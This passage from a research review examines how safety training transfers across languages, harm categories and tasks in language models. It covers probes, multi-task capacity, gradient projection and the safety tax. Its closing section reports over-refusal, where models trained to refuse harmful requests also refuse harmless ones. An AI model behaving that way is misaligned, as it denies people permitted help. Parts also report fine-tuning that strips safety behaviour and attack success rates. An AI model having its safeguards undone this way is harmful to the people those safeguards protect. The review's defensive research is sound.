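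At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in every version. Given a random harmful request and a random harmless one, they scored the harmful one higher at least 99.87% of the time, even in a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

The change appeared at the end of the chat template, just before the answer, where the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% in the versions that still refused. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, which had stayed where they were. Across all 138 versions, the more compliance had risen, the less separation remained (a rank correlation of −0.87).

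Fine-tuning might disturb everything at this position, since the model computes the first word of each training answer there. Cao and colleagues checked this with a probe for the length of the request, which is unrelated to harm. The probe's separation also fell, to 72% of its original value where refusal had survived and 58% where it had weakened. So the disturbance is partly general, but the harm signal tracked the loss of refusal much more closely than the length signal did.

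In terms of shared representations, fine-tuning left the feature intact and changed something in the head. A shared feature can therefore survive but no longer produce the behaviour. Finding that a model represents two harms in the same way makes it plausible that refusal training on one will carry over to the other, but only a test of behaviour can show that it does.

The result also suggests a safeguard that doesn't rely on the model to refuse. A developer could attach the original probe to the fine-tuned model and block the requests it flags. At its original threshold, the probe missed at most 3% of harmful requests when applied at the last token of each request.

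But that figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the harmful and harmless requests were easy to tell apart. The harmful ones came from two standard collections of openly harmful prompts, and the harmless ones were everyday instructions. Even before fine-tuning, the probes performed worse on requests from other sources. Cao and colleagues also claim only that the activations contain information about whether a request is harmful, not that the model uses it.

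### English safety training in other languages

Languages are the clearest natural experiment for testing shared features because translating a request usually leaves the right response unchanged. When it does, a failure in the new language can't be because a different rule applies.

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) trained several multilingual models to prefer non-toxic continuations of text, using pairs of better and worse examples in English only. The models also became less toxic in other languages. The paper attributes this to individual units that produce toxic text in many languages, so weakening them through English training also reduces toxicity in the others.

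A simple test called bilingual sentence retrieval could predict how well the training carried over to a language. The test uses the model's internal representations to pick out an English sentence's translation from a set of candidates. This works only if the model represents a sentence and its translation similarly, so the test roughly measures how well the model has learned $\tau$. The study covered only languages with a fair amount of available text and did not examine toxicity specific to one culture.

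Safety training in English may still have a weaker effect in other languages. Yoon and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. They then trained one copy on 20,000 English safety examples and the other on 20,000 more instructions unrelated to safety. Both copies answered requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, and another model judged which answer was more helpful. It rated the answer from the copy without safety training more helpful 57.9% of the time in English, but only 39.5 to 43.8% of the time in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai.

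Yoon and colleagues infer that the English safety training is less active in the other languages, and so reduces helpfulness less there. The comparison is imperfect because the second copy's extra instructions were multilingual, while the safety examples were all in English. But extra practice in Thai should make that copy's Thai answers more helpful, which would push the figures in the opposite direction from the reported pattern. More seriously, the experiment measured lost helpfulness, not harm avoided.

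Caution can also transfer without the judgement needed to apply it well. In released versions of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, safety training improved safety by fairly similar amounts across languages but reduced the helpfulness of harmless answers more in other languages than in English. Much of the loss came from answers that complied with the request but contained less useful detail, which a count of refusals would miss.

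### Four languages left out of training

Models that write out their reasoning before answering show more directly where transfer between languages fails. They often reason in English even when the user writes in another language. In *ACTR*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found cases where Qwen3-8B's reasoning identified the danger but its answer was still harmful. On one set of harmful requests, this happened in 8.9% of cases in Bengali and 14% in Nepali, but never in English.

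To test whether the model's reasoning was simply worse when the request was in Nepali, they replaced it with the reasoning the model had produced for the English version of the same request. The share of successful attacks, averaged over six languages, barely changed, falling from 16.1% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B and from 8.4% to 8.0% in Gemma-4-12B. The weak point therefore seems to be the step from the reasoning to the answer. Cao and colleagues found a similar failure, but here the harm signal is a written judgement and the cause is a change of language.

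*ACTR* strengthens that step with reinforcement learning. Another model checks whether the reasoning and the answer take the same position on the request, and rewards agreement whether or not the answer is safe. The training changes only the small set of parameters that strongly affect the answer when the model reasons first but not when it answers directly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained on harmful requests in Chinese, Korean, Thai, Afrikaans, Nepali and Bengali, then tested the models on four languages not used in this training. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

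| Language | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Gemma-4-12B before | Gemma-4-12B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 62.9 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| Javanese | 12.7 | 0.6 | 10.8 | 8.6 |
| Bulgarian | 11.8 | 1.0 | 10.8 | 5.4 |
| Vietnamese | 6.7 | 2.2 | 7.6 | 5.1 |

The rate fell in all eight cases. Most of the average improvement in Qwen3-8B came from Swahili, but the average rate across the other languages still fell from about 10.4% to 1.3%. Gemma-4-12B improved less, and hardly at all in Javanese.

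This is good evidence of zero-shot transfer between languages, but it doesn't show that *ACTR*'s choice of parameters was responsible. In a control experiment, the team trained the same number of randomly chosen parameters in the same way. Across the original languages, attacks on Qwen3-8B then succeeded almost as rarely as with *ACTR*'s parameters (1.3% compared with 0.4% on one test set, down from 10.3% before training). But the control model refused 52% of harmless requests in a standard test, while the *ACTR* model refused 6.4%, up from 4.4% before training.

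The only result reported for the four new languages is how often attacks succeeded. The low refusal rate in the standard test suggests that the models did not simply start refusing everything in Swahili, but only a test with harmless Swahili requests would settle this.

### Languages with very little text

The models in these experiments had probably been trained on a reasonable amount of text in most of the languages tested. *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 released models in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur, for which far less text is available. Its benchmark includes multiple-choice safety questions, translated from Chinese and checked by experts, on topics such as discrimination and people's rights.

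The average safety scores were 50 out of 100 in Tibetan, 48 in Mongolian and 57 in Uyghur. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 71 and 83. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that safety training does not transfer reliably to these languages.

These figures don't measure transfer directly, however. They include no scores for the same questions in Chinese or English, so we can't tell how much the change of language lowered the models' scores. A model may also choose a wrong answer because it can't understand the question, which would be a failure of language comprehension rather than safety.

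Poor language skills don't explain the whole pattern, though. Qwen2.5-32B did better on general tasks in Uyghur (43) than in Tibetan (36), but its safety score was 38 in Uyghur and 73 in Tibetan. Mistral-7B had almost the same general score in Mongolian (24) and Uyghur (25), but its safety scores were 19 and 69. These gaps might reflect real differences in safety, or a weak model's tendency to pick a particular option when it can't process the question. Either way, a developer could not have predicted these models' safety scores from their general ability in the language.

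### From new languages to new harms

By Ben-David and Schuller's definition, refusing harmful requests in English and in Tibetan are closely related tasks for anyone who can translate between the two languages. They may be almost unrelated for a model that has read very little Tibetan. Transfer therefore depends on what the model has learned about the link between the tasks, which explains why sentence retrieval could predict it. (Another way to measure relatedness inside a model is to compare the parameter changes that two tasks call for.)

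New kinds of harm are a harder case than new languages. Pretraining text contains many sentences that mean the same thing in two languages, which helps a model learn to represent them alike. There is no similar supply of fraud requests paired with equivalent requests about weapons. Both kinds of request share the general harm signal, so the closest counterpart to sentence retrieval would be measuring how well a new harm's vector matches the general one. In the made-up fraud example, their cosine similarity is 0.6.

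We don't yet know whether this number predicts transfer, because Park and colleagues trained no models. A researcher could find out by giving a model refusal training on ten of the eleven categories, testing it on the last, and repeating this for each category. If the general signal matters as much as it appears to, the categories that match it best should improve most. The researcher would have to measure the signal just before the answer as well as at the end of the request, because Cao and colleagues found that a perfectly preserved signal at the earlier position does not predict whether the model will refuse.

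The method would also miss features that concern the model's own character more than the request, such as those for a harmful persona. It could only work for harms that the model recognises to some degree, which excludes many breaches of a company's own procedures.

Some harms are hard to recognise because both the language and the subject are new to the model. An insult may depend on local history, or a request may be dangerous only because of how people use a traditional medicine. Li, Cao and colleagues found that models scored 11 to 14 points lower on knowledge specific to the three minority cultures than on knowledge translated from Chinese benchmarks. They tested knowledge rather than safety, but a model that lacks the local knowledge can't recognise such a harm, however well it translates the text.

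## When tasks compete for limited capacity

The theory of shared representations assumes that the shared part of a model has enough capacity for every feature the tasks need. If it has too little, the model has to drop some features, so training on one task can displace features that another task needs. Too much capacity can also be a problem, because the model can then learn each task separately without learning what the tasks have in common.

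### Shared layers that are too wide or too narrow

*Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) works out both cases for linear tasks. Suppose there are $t$ tasks, and the right rule for task $j$ is a list of weights $\theta_j$, one for each input value. The model has a shared layer $B$ of width $r$ and a separate head $w_j$ for each task, so its rule for task $j$ is $Bw_j$.

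If $r$ is at least $t$, the layer has room for one feature per task. The first feature can be $\theta_1$, the second $\theta_2$ and so on, and each head uses only its own. Wu and colleagues proved that this solution minimises the training error. Each task then gets the same rule it would have learned alone, so nothing transfers. This doesn't harm a task with plenty of data, but a rule learned from ten noisy examples will still overfit them.

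If the layer's width $r$ is smaller than the number of tasks $t$, the tasks have to share features, and the result depends on how much their rules have in common. Suppose there are eight tasks whose rules all have length one and are at right angles to each other. In the simplest case, the total squared error is $8 - r$. A layer of width two therefore has an error of 6, compared with 0 for eight separate models and 8 for a model that always predicts zero. If the eight rules were instead multiples of one another, a width of one would be enough.

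Wu and colleagues therefore recommend making the shared part smaller than the separate models combined. They tested this on six text-classification tasks with an LSTM, an older type of language network. The best shared network had a width of 100, while the best separate networks had a combined width of 1,205. Average accuracy was 85.1% with sharing and 82.6% without. But the whole gain came from two film-review tasks. Accuracy on the other four fell by an average of 0.8 percentage points, and on one of them, sorting questions by type, it fell from 85.7% to 78.7%.

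Sharing features can also cause interference when a network must do two tasks at once. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (Ravi, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) studies a simulated drone that locates and identifies objects from camera images or GPS positions. A network learns such tasks faster when they share features, but the tasks then interfere if it runs them in a single pass. Using separate features avoids this interference but makes learning slower.

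### The same rule on different inputs

Two tasks can interfere even when their rules are almost identical. Wu and colleagues showed this with three artificial tasks and a shared layer of width one. Tasks 2 and 3 had the same rule, which had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the rule for task 1, the target. The inputs of tasks 1 and 2 varied strongly in the same few directions, while those of task 3 varied strongly in different ones.

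Training with task 2 improved performance on the target, but training with task 3 worsened it unless task 3 had a great many examples. A dataset determines a rule precisely only in the directions in which its inputs vary a lot. Task 3 therefore gave imprecise information about the directions that mattered most for the target, while its precise information was about directions that hardly mattered. Hanneke and Kpotufe found that correctly labelled data can be useless for another task with the same rule. Here such data is harmful because the narrow layer forces both tasks to use a single feature.

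Wu and colleagues also proved that a source task with enough data will help a sufficiently similar target task. Let $\kappa$ be the ratio between the strongest and weakest variation in the target's inputs, and $\phi$ the angle between the source and target rules. With enough source data, and ignoring noise in the target's labels, the relative error in the target's rule is at most $6c$, where $c$ is at least $\kappa\sin\phi$. The source data required grows as $1/c^4$.

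The theorem gives a useful guarantee only when the two rules are nearly parallel. A cosine of 0.96 means a sine of 0.28, so even with $\kappa = 1$ the bound allows an error of 168%, which is too loose to guarantee anything. The bound falls to 10% only if the rules are less than one degree apart. The theorem explains why more source data helps, but it doesn't cover the three-task example.

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues give each task a trainable matrix that realigns its inputs before they reach the shared part of the model. On five language tasks, this raised the average score of BERT, an early language model, by 2.35%. But each matrix has to be learned from examples of its task, so the method cannot help with tasks that are absent from training.

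Chat requests and records of tool use are plausibly related in the same way as tasks 1 and 3. The rule against causing harm is much the same for both, but the inputs vary in different ways. This is an inference, since nobody has measured the effect in a language model's safety training.

### A limit on what shared features can tell

Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, derived a limit that doesn't depend on linear rules or on how the model learns. It uses three quantities from information theory, all in bits:

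- The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about a label $Y$. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit.
- The information $I(Z;Y)$ is the amount by which knowing the features $Z$ reduces that uncertainty.
- The total correlation $TC$ measures how much the labels of different tasks overlap. It is the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of all of them together.

Let $X$ be the input, $Z$ the shared features, $Y_1, \dots, Y_t$ the right labels for the $t$ tasks, and $Y$ all the labels together. The information that the features provide about each task, added up, is

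$$\sum_j I(Z;Y_j) = \sum_j H(Y_j) - \sum_j H(Y_j \mid Z).$$

By the definition of total correlation, the first sum on the right equals $H(Y) + TC(Y)$. The second equals $H(Y \mid Z) + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the overlap that remains between the labels once we know $Z$. Subtracting gives

$$\sum_j I(Z;Y_j) = I(Z;Y) + TC(Y) - \Delta.$$

The model computes $Z$ from the input alone, so $Z$ can't contain more information about the labels than about the input. If the shared part can carry at most $C_s$ bits about the input, $I(Z;Y)$ is at most $C_s$. Since $\Delta$ is never negative,

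$$\sum_j I(Z;Y_j) \;\le\; C_s + TC(Y).$$

Suppose eight tasks share a two-bit channel, and each task's label is equally likely to be yes or no.

| Labels | Entropy of all labels together | $TC$ | Limit on the sum | Limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Four pairs of identical labels | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Two groups of four identical labels | 2 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
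| All identical | 1 | 7 | 9 | 1 |

In the last row, the 9-bit limit exceeds the 8 bits that the labels contain when we count them separately, so capacity is no longer a constraint. In the first row, the average of 0.25 bits per task means the average error rate can't be below about 21%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The inequality does not determine which tasks lose information. The channel could carry two of the eight independent labels perfectly and nothing about the other six, or a little about each. Keeping $b$ bits about every task requires a capacity of at least $tb - TC$, so capacity must grow with the number of tasks unless the new tasks overlap with the old ones.

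Khan concludes that negative transfer is unavoidable when capacity is fixed and overlap is low. That is true if joint training is compared with training a separate full-sized model for each task. Eight two-bit channels could carry the eight independent labels, but eight channels that share a total of two bits would do no better than a single two-bit channel.

### Sharing within groups of tasks

A developer can also divide the tasks into groups and give each group its own, smaller shared part. Khan compares this with one part shared by all tasks, keeping the total capacity the same. The change in total information is

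$$\Big(\Delta_{\text{all}} - \sum_g \Delta_g\Big) - TC_{\text{between}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{all}}$ is the remaining overlap with one shared part, $\Delta_g$ is the same quantity within group $g$, and $TC_{\text{between}}$ is the overlap between labels in different groups. Grouping helps if the expression is positive. The proof requires every shared part to use its whole capacity for information about its own tasks' labels; otherwise the formula has another term.

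Suppose two tasks have independent yes-or-no labels and the model has one bit of capacity. A shared feature that indicates only whether the labels are equal contains one bit about the pair but nothing about either label, so $\Delta_{\text{all}}$ is 1. If the tasks form separate groups and the first gets the whole bit, the model learns the first label exactly, a gain of one bit. If the labels were identical, a shared bit would provide both, and splitting the tasks would lose one bit.

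The first example also shows a weakness in the comparison, because a single shared part could have encoded the first label too. One shared part can contain all the groups' features within the same total capacity, so the best possible global sharing is never worse than grouping. Grouping can do better only when training fails to find those features.

Khan's experiments fit this reading. They added low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices, to a frozen BERT model. An adapter's rank limits how many separate directions it can use. The tasks were to detect twelve emotions in short texts. The score was the chance that the model ranks a text with the emotion above one without it. With a total rank of 8, one shared adapter scored 0.708, while adapters for groups of similar tasks scored 0.821. Groups formed by similarity also did better than random groups of the same sizes.

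But the shared adapter did not improve when a higher rank gave it more capacity. It scored 0.744 at rank 4, 0.596 at rank 24 and 0.682 at rank 32. If capacity had been limiting its score, the extra rank should have helped, so training difficulty is a more likely explanation. On a more varied set of eight language tasks, grouping raised the average score only from 0.712 to 0.723 at rank 8.

### When gradient similarity measures overlap

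The total correlation of real tasks is hard to compute, so developers often compare gradients instead and group tasks that call for similar parameter changes. Khan proved that this works in a model where the inputs follow a normal distribution and each label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus independent noise.

In that model, the cosine between two tasks' gradients at the start of training has the same sign as the correlation between their labels. If all tasks have equally noisy labels and equally strong signals, the cosine and the correlation also rank pairs of tasks in the same order. Both results require whitened gradients, which are computed after rescaling the inputs so that they vary equally in all directions.

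Plain gradients can make tasks look similar when they have no overlap. Suppose the input consists of two independent values with variances of 100 and 1, and two tasks have rules that weight these values by $(1, 10)$ and $(1, -10)$. Their labels are uncorrelated, since $100 \times 1 \times 1 - 1 \times 10 \times 10 = 0$. But their plain gradients are proportional to $(100, 10)$ and $(100, -10)$, which have a cosine of 0.98, so a developer who relied on them would group the two tasks.

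Opposing gradients can also be misleading. For two such labels with correlation $\rho$, the total correlation is $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-\rho^2)$, which is 0.74 bits whether $\rho$ is 0.8 or −0.8. Tasks whose gradients conflict strongly may therefore overlap a great deal and need the same feature with opposite signs. For example, one company may want an agent to ask before deleting files, while another may want it to delete them without asking. Both policies depend on recognising a deletion, and only the heads need to differ.

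A measure that works well for pairs of tasks may fail for larger sets. In *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities*, Li, Ju and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict which communities the members of a social network belong to, with one task per community. Performance on a target task began to fall once they added more than two other tasks, even though each had helped when paired with the target. Scores based on pairs, including one based on gradients, became worse at predicting negative transfer as the sets grew from 2 to 20 tasks.

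The paper's own method averages the results of training on many random sets of tasks and stayed accurate for the larger sets. It needed up to 2,000 training runs for 100 tasks, which is practical for small networks but hardly for large language models.

### Whether larger models remove the problem

If tasks interfere because the model has too little capacity, a larger model should reduce the interference. Zhang, Hayes and Kanan (2021) tested this in *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning*, using image classifiers of 29,000 to 1.8 million parameters trained on pairs of datasets. They measured interference as the share of images that a network trained on one dataset got right but a network trained on both got wrong. They measured transfer as the share of the single-dataset network's mistakes that the joint network corrected.

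As the networks grew, interference fell and transfer rose, but each increase in size helped less than the last. Even the largest networks showed some interference. However, two networks trained on the same data also disagree on some images, so part of the measured interference and transfer is probably ordinary variation between networks.

Transfer persisted in the wider networks, although Wu and colleagues' proposition might suggest otherwise. The proposition shows only that one of the best fits to the training data has no transfer. Training can evidently reach solutions in which tasks share features, even when the network has room to represent the tasks separately.

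*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for which tasks don't get capacity in a small model. Under this theory, a shared layer of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength in that task.

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the training data and has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A rare safety task makes up the other 5% and needs one feature of strength 1. Multiplying each feature's strength by its task's share of the data gives utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06 for the common task's first four features, and 0.05 for the safety feature. A layer of width four drops the safety feature completely, although the layer could easily represent that feature. The developer can either widen the layer to five or raise the safety task's share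 of the data. At 12%, the safety feature would rank third.

Huang and colleagues tested the theory by training language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with small artificial tasks, such as comparing symbols in a hidden order. Only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. To see why, the team examined the neurons most involved in the comparison task. In a model with 20 million parameters, the gradients from ordinary text often pointed along the task's direction, with an average cosine of 0.10 that varied widely. In a model with a billion parameters, the average was close to zero, so ordinary text hardly disturbed what the model had learned about the task.

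The model also learned the task less well when examples arrived in large batches with long gaps between them than when the same number arrived steadily. If this holds for safety training, developers should spread rare safety examples through the data rather than put them in one block. The experiments did not involve safety behaviour or models above 4 billion parameters.

In other experiments, enlarging the network did not eliminate interference. Li and colleagues paired one target task with the source task that harmed it most, then widened the shared network from 32 to 2,048 neurons per layer. At every width, joint training gave worse results than training on the target alone. They attributed this to differences between the communities, which adding neurons does not remove. They tested only one pair of tasks.

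The evidence from language models is mixed:

- *Mathematics.* *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that interference during reinforcement learning on mathematics was more severe in a model with 7 billion parameters than in one with 1.5 billion.
- *Transfer across tasks and languages.* In *Donors and Recipients* (2025), the rate of harmful transfer after fine-tuning varied only mildly with size and was highest in medium-sized models.
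- *Several subjects at once.* *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared reinforcement learning on several domains with the same method on mathematics alone. The multi-domain model did better on 16 of 30 competition problems and worse on 11, so a positive average concealed a good deal of interference.

When training covers only one of two tasks, shared components can make the model worse at the other. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) identified the components that mattered most for each of several very different tasks, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The more of these components two tasks shared, the more fine-tuning on one reduced performance on the other. In joint training, the second task's data would have counteracted changes that harmed performance on that task.

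A larger model has more capacity to divide among tasks, which helps when they need different features. It helps much less when they need the same features to behave differently, or when one task's data poorly represents what another needs. This would explain why interference between tasks falls with model size in some experiments and persists in others.

### What researchers have measured for safety

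Most of the evidence on model size and safety comes from comparing finished models. *aiXamine* (2026) found that safety scores within several model families rose almost in proportion to size up to about 4 billion parameters, though the method of safety training mattered more than size. The paper suggests that smaller models may lack the capacity to generalise safety principles. They may also just understand the requests less well.

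*The Alignment Veto* (2025) measured how much more often models refuse sensitive questions than harmless ones. Across 17 models, this gap had no clear relation to model size (a rank correlation of 0.17), though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect. In two model families, the gap grew with each stage of post-training.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, found no earlier work that directly measures how the effort needed to reach a fixed level of safety depends on model size. In a pilot study, he fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters until they met set targets. The computation needed to correct stated dispositions, such as a wish for power, grew roughly as model size to the power 0.48, so a model 150 times larger needed about 11 times as much. The computation needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size. The result for sycophancy, the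 habit of agreeing with the user, was inconclusive.

The growth became steeper among the largest models, so the trend may not continue. The pilot also trained a separate adapter for each problem, so the corrections never competed for the same parameters. It shows that larger models can be corrected with relatively little capacity, but not that several corrections can fit in one adapter.

Applying Khan's inequality to safety training requires inference, because the inequality concerns several labels for one input, whereas a refusal in chat and a decision about a payment usually involve different inputs. Nobody knows the capacity of a large language model in the inequality's terms, either. If it does carry over, refusals on different subjects should need little extra capacity because they share a general harm signal, while a hundred unrelated company procedures would need much more.

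Capacity is most likely to matter when safety training changes only a small added part of the model. For example, Dai and colleagues' defence let more attacks through with one added vector than with eight.

Researchers could test directly whether capacity is the constraint by training models of several sizes from one family on 2, 8 and 32 safety procedures, with the same number of examples for each procedure. For comparison, they would train other copies on one procedure each. If capacity is the constraint, the harm from adding procedures should shrink as the models grow, and it should be smaller for procedures that overlap. Harm that persists in the largest models would point to conflict between the procedures. Researchers could also test all the models on procedures left out of training, to see whether the larger ones learn what the procedures have in common or store each one separately.

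## When training on one task harms another

Tasks can conflict even in a model with plenty of capacity, because a change to shared parameters that helps one task may hurt another. Training can also worsen a model's behaviour on tasks that were not part of the training. For example, a model trained to refuse harmful requests may get worse at mathematics, and one trained to write insecure code may start recommending crimes.

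### Updates that pull in opposite directions

For each task, the gradient of the loss is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and training takes a step the other way. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative:

$$\cos\phi = \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|} < 0.$$

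A small step that lowers the loss on one task then raises it on the other. Their method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that works against the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2,$$

and likewise for $g_2$. It leaves the gradients alone if they don't conflict.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, a customer's task has the gradient $(1,0)$ and a safety task has the gradient $(-0.6,0.8)$. Both have length one and their dot product is $-0.6$, so the cosine is also $-0.6$. The corrected task gradient is

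$$(1,0) + 0.6\,(-0.6,0.8) = (0.64,0.48).$$

This is perpendicular to the safety gradient, so a small step along it leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order. The corrected safety gradient is $(0,0.8)$.

The two corrected gradients add up to $(0.64,1.28)$, which is 1.6 times the sum of the original ones, $(0.4,0.8)$, so PCGrad only lengthens the step in this example. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves more generally that PCGrad amounts to reweighting the tasks' losses at each step.

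The reweighting matters when one gradient is much larger than the other. If the task gradient is $(10,0)$, the plain sum is $(9.4,0.8)$, and a step along it makes safety worse. PCGrad multiplies the task gradient by 1.06 and the safety gradient by 7, which gives $(6.4,5.6)$, and a step along this sum improves both tasks. This fits Yu and colleagues' view that conflict does little harm unless one gradient also dominates and the loss curves sharply. They expect a step then to help the dominant task less, and harm the other task more, than predicted from the gradients. On a hard set of reinforcement learning tasks, PCGrad improved results by more than 30 percentage points.

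With two tasks, PCGrad can get stuck where the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because each correction then removes the whole gradient. Yu and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because training estimates gradients from small, noisy batches. With more than two tasks, PCGrad makes its corrections in random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) suggests that, because this order matters, removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

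PCGrad also needs data from both tasks to compute their gradients, so it can't protect a task that nobody thought to include.

### Projection in safety training

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a few harmful examples in that data can undo the model's safety training. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine similarity between the gradient from the customer's data and the gradient of a safety loss, where a negative value means the two conflict. It was 0.02 when the data was harmless, −0.05 when a quarter of it was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was.

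SafeGrad corrects only the customer's gradient, so safety takes priority. In the two-parameter example, the combined update would be $(0.04,1.28)$, which makes as much progress on safety as the safety gradient alone but almost none on the task. The measured conflicts are much milder. With a cosine of −0.16 and gradients of equal length, the combined update would make about 81% as much progress on the task as the customer's gradient alone.

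In the main experiment, the customer's data contained 1,000 examples. Most were for judging the sentiment of a text, and between 5 and 25% were harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, Gemma-3-4B gave unsafe answers to an average of 49.4% of harmful requests. Mixing 100 safety examples into the data reduced this to 22.8%, and SafeGrad reduced it to 4.0% with the same number of safety examples. Accuracy on the customer's task was 93.7% with SafeGrad and 94.3% with ordinary fine-tuning.

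SafeGrad's lower rate of unsafe answers is due partly to its richer safety loss, not just the projection. This loss keeps the model's token probabilities close to those of the original safe model. When 20% of the data was harmful, the rate of unsafe answers was 4.4% with this loss, 11.7% when SafeGrad trained the model to imitate example refusals instead, and 32.7% with mixing. Even the simpler version of SafeGrad computes a safety gradient at every step, whereas safety examples make up only about a tenth of the data in mixing. A fair test of the projection would compare SafeGrad with and without it, keeping everything else the same. SafeGrad also used nearly four times the GPU resources of ordinary fine-tuning. Its test requests came from the same collection as its safety examples, so the results concern protecting a familiar behaviour, not extending it to new tasks.

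Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use projection the other way around, to protect general ability from safety training. Every few training steps, their method computes gradients on small sets of ordinary data, such as one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. It then removes the part of the safety gradient that lies along them.

The tests of projection used two models that went through supervised fine-tuning and then preference tuning for safety. Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-following score fell from 64.3 to 51.9 with ordinary training but only to 64.0 with projection, and each of its four safety scores differed by at most about two points between the two methods. Llama-3.1-8B's instruction-following score fell from 67.3 to 43.3 with ordinary training and to 57.7 with projection, but one of its safety scores was worse with projection, at 45.8 compared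 with 59.4.

Unlike PCGrad, this method removes the part of a safety update that lies along the chosen directions even when it would have helped general ability. If the general gradient is $(1,0)$ and the safety gradient is $(0.6,0.8)$, their dot product is positive, so PCGrad changes nothing, but Sun and colleagues' method reduces the safety gradient to $(0,0.8)$. The method protects only the abilities those directions represent, and only to first order.

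A developer who wants to balance two goals instead of putting one first can use the conflict-averse method from 2021, which starts from the average of the goals' gradients and looks nearby for the update that most helps the goal that gains least. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) adapt this method to preference tuning for goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They argue that in language models the correction can overshoot towards the goal the developer cares less about, so they cap each goal's coefficient in the correction at the weight the developer gave it. They prove that training then approaches points where no small change improves every goal at once. At such a point, handling gradients better can't help any further, and the developer has to decide which goal to sacrifice.

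### How refusal training can damage reasoning

The safety tax is the loss of general ability caused by safety training. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in s1.1-7B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers. They fine-tuned the model on about 1,000 examples from DirectRefusal, a dataset that pairs harmful requests with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. Its average score on three safety tests rose from 38.3% to 99.5%, but its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 81.4% to 10.2%.

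They attribute this to safety examples that other models or people wrote in a style the model would not have used. Learning to imitate these examples also moves the model away from its own way of reasoning about mathematics. To reduce the mismatch, they asked the model to rewrite the reasoning and answer in each example in its own words. They kept the original text wherever the rewrite was too long or commented on the instructions, and then trained the model on the result.

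The table shows the effect for DirectRefusal and two datasets with more elaborate reasoning. All figures are percentages.

| Safety dataset | MATH500, original wording | MATH500, reworded | Safety, original wording | Safety, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 10.2 | 65.6 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 54.3 | 64.4 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 20.0 | 59.0 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewording the training data recovered 78% of the lost MATH500 accuracy for DirectRefusal, 64% for R1-ACT and 37% for STAR-1. A model with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern: its average on four reasoning tests fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original DirectRefusal data, but only to 60.1% with the reworded data.

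Xie and colleagues support their explanation with a correlation. The more original safety data they used, the less the model's answers to MATH500 problems resembled its earlier ones, and the lower its accuracy. Using a larger share of reworded data had the opposite effect. But a model that has stopped reasoning properly will give different answers whatever the cause, so this similarity partly measures the damage itself. Rewording also replaces a fixed, very short piece of reasoning with more varied text, which could help for reasons unrelated to the model's own style.

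How the model is trained also matters. When the team trained a small adapter at a lower learning rate instead of changing all the parameters, the reworded DirectRefusal data raised average safety to 98.7% without reducing reasoning performance. The original data left the safety scores unchanged. A developer may therefore be able to avoid much of the loss in reasoning by making smaller changes to the model, provided that the examples are close to what it would write anyway. Similarly, Dai and colleagues found that their defence worked better with the agent's own safe answers than with those of a more capable model.

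### Refusing harmless requests

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones that resemble them. This form of negative transfer is called over-refusal. The XSTest benchmark measures it with questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

Before safety training, s1.1-7B refused none of these questions. After training on 1,000 examples from either DirectRefusal or STAR-1, it refused about half. With 959 examples from R1-ACT, it refused only 19%. R1-ACT includes examples in which the model reasons that a request is harmless and then answers it.

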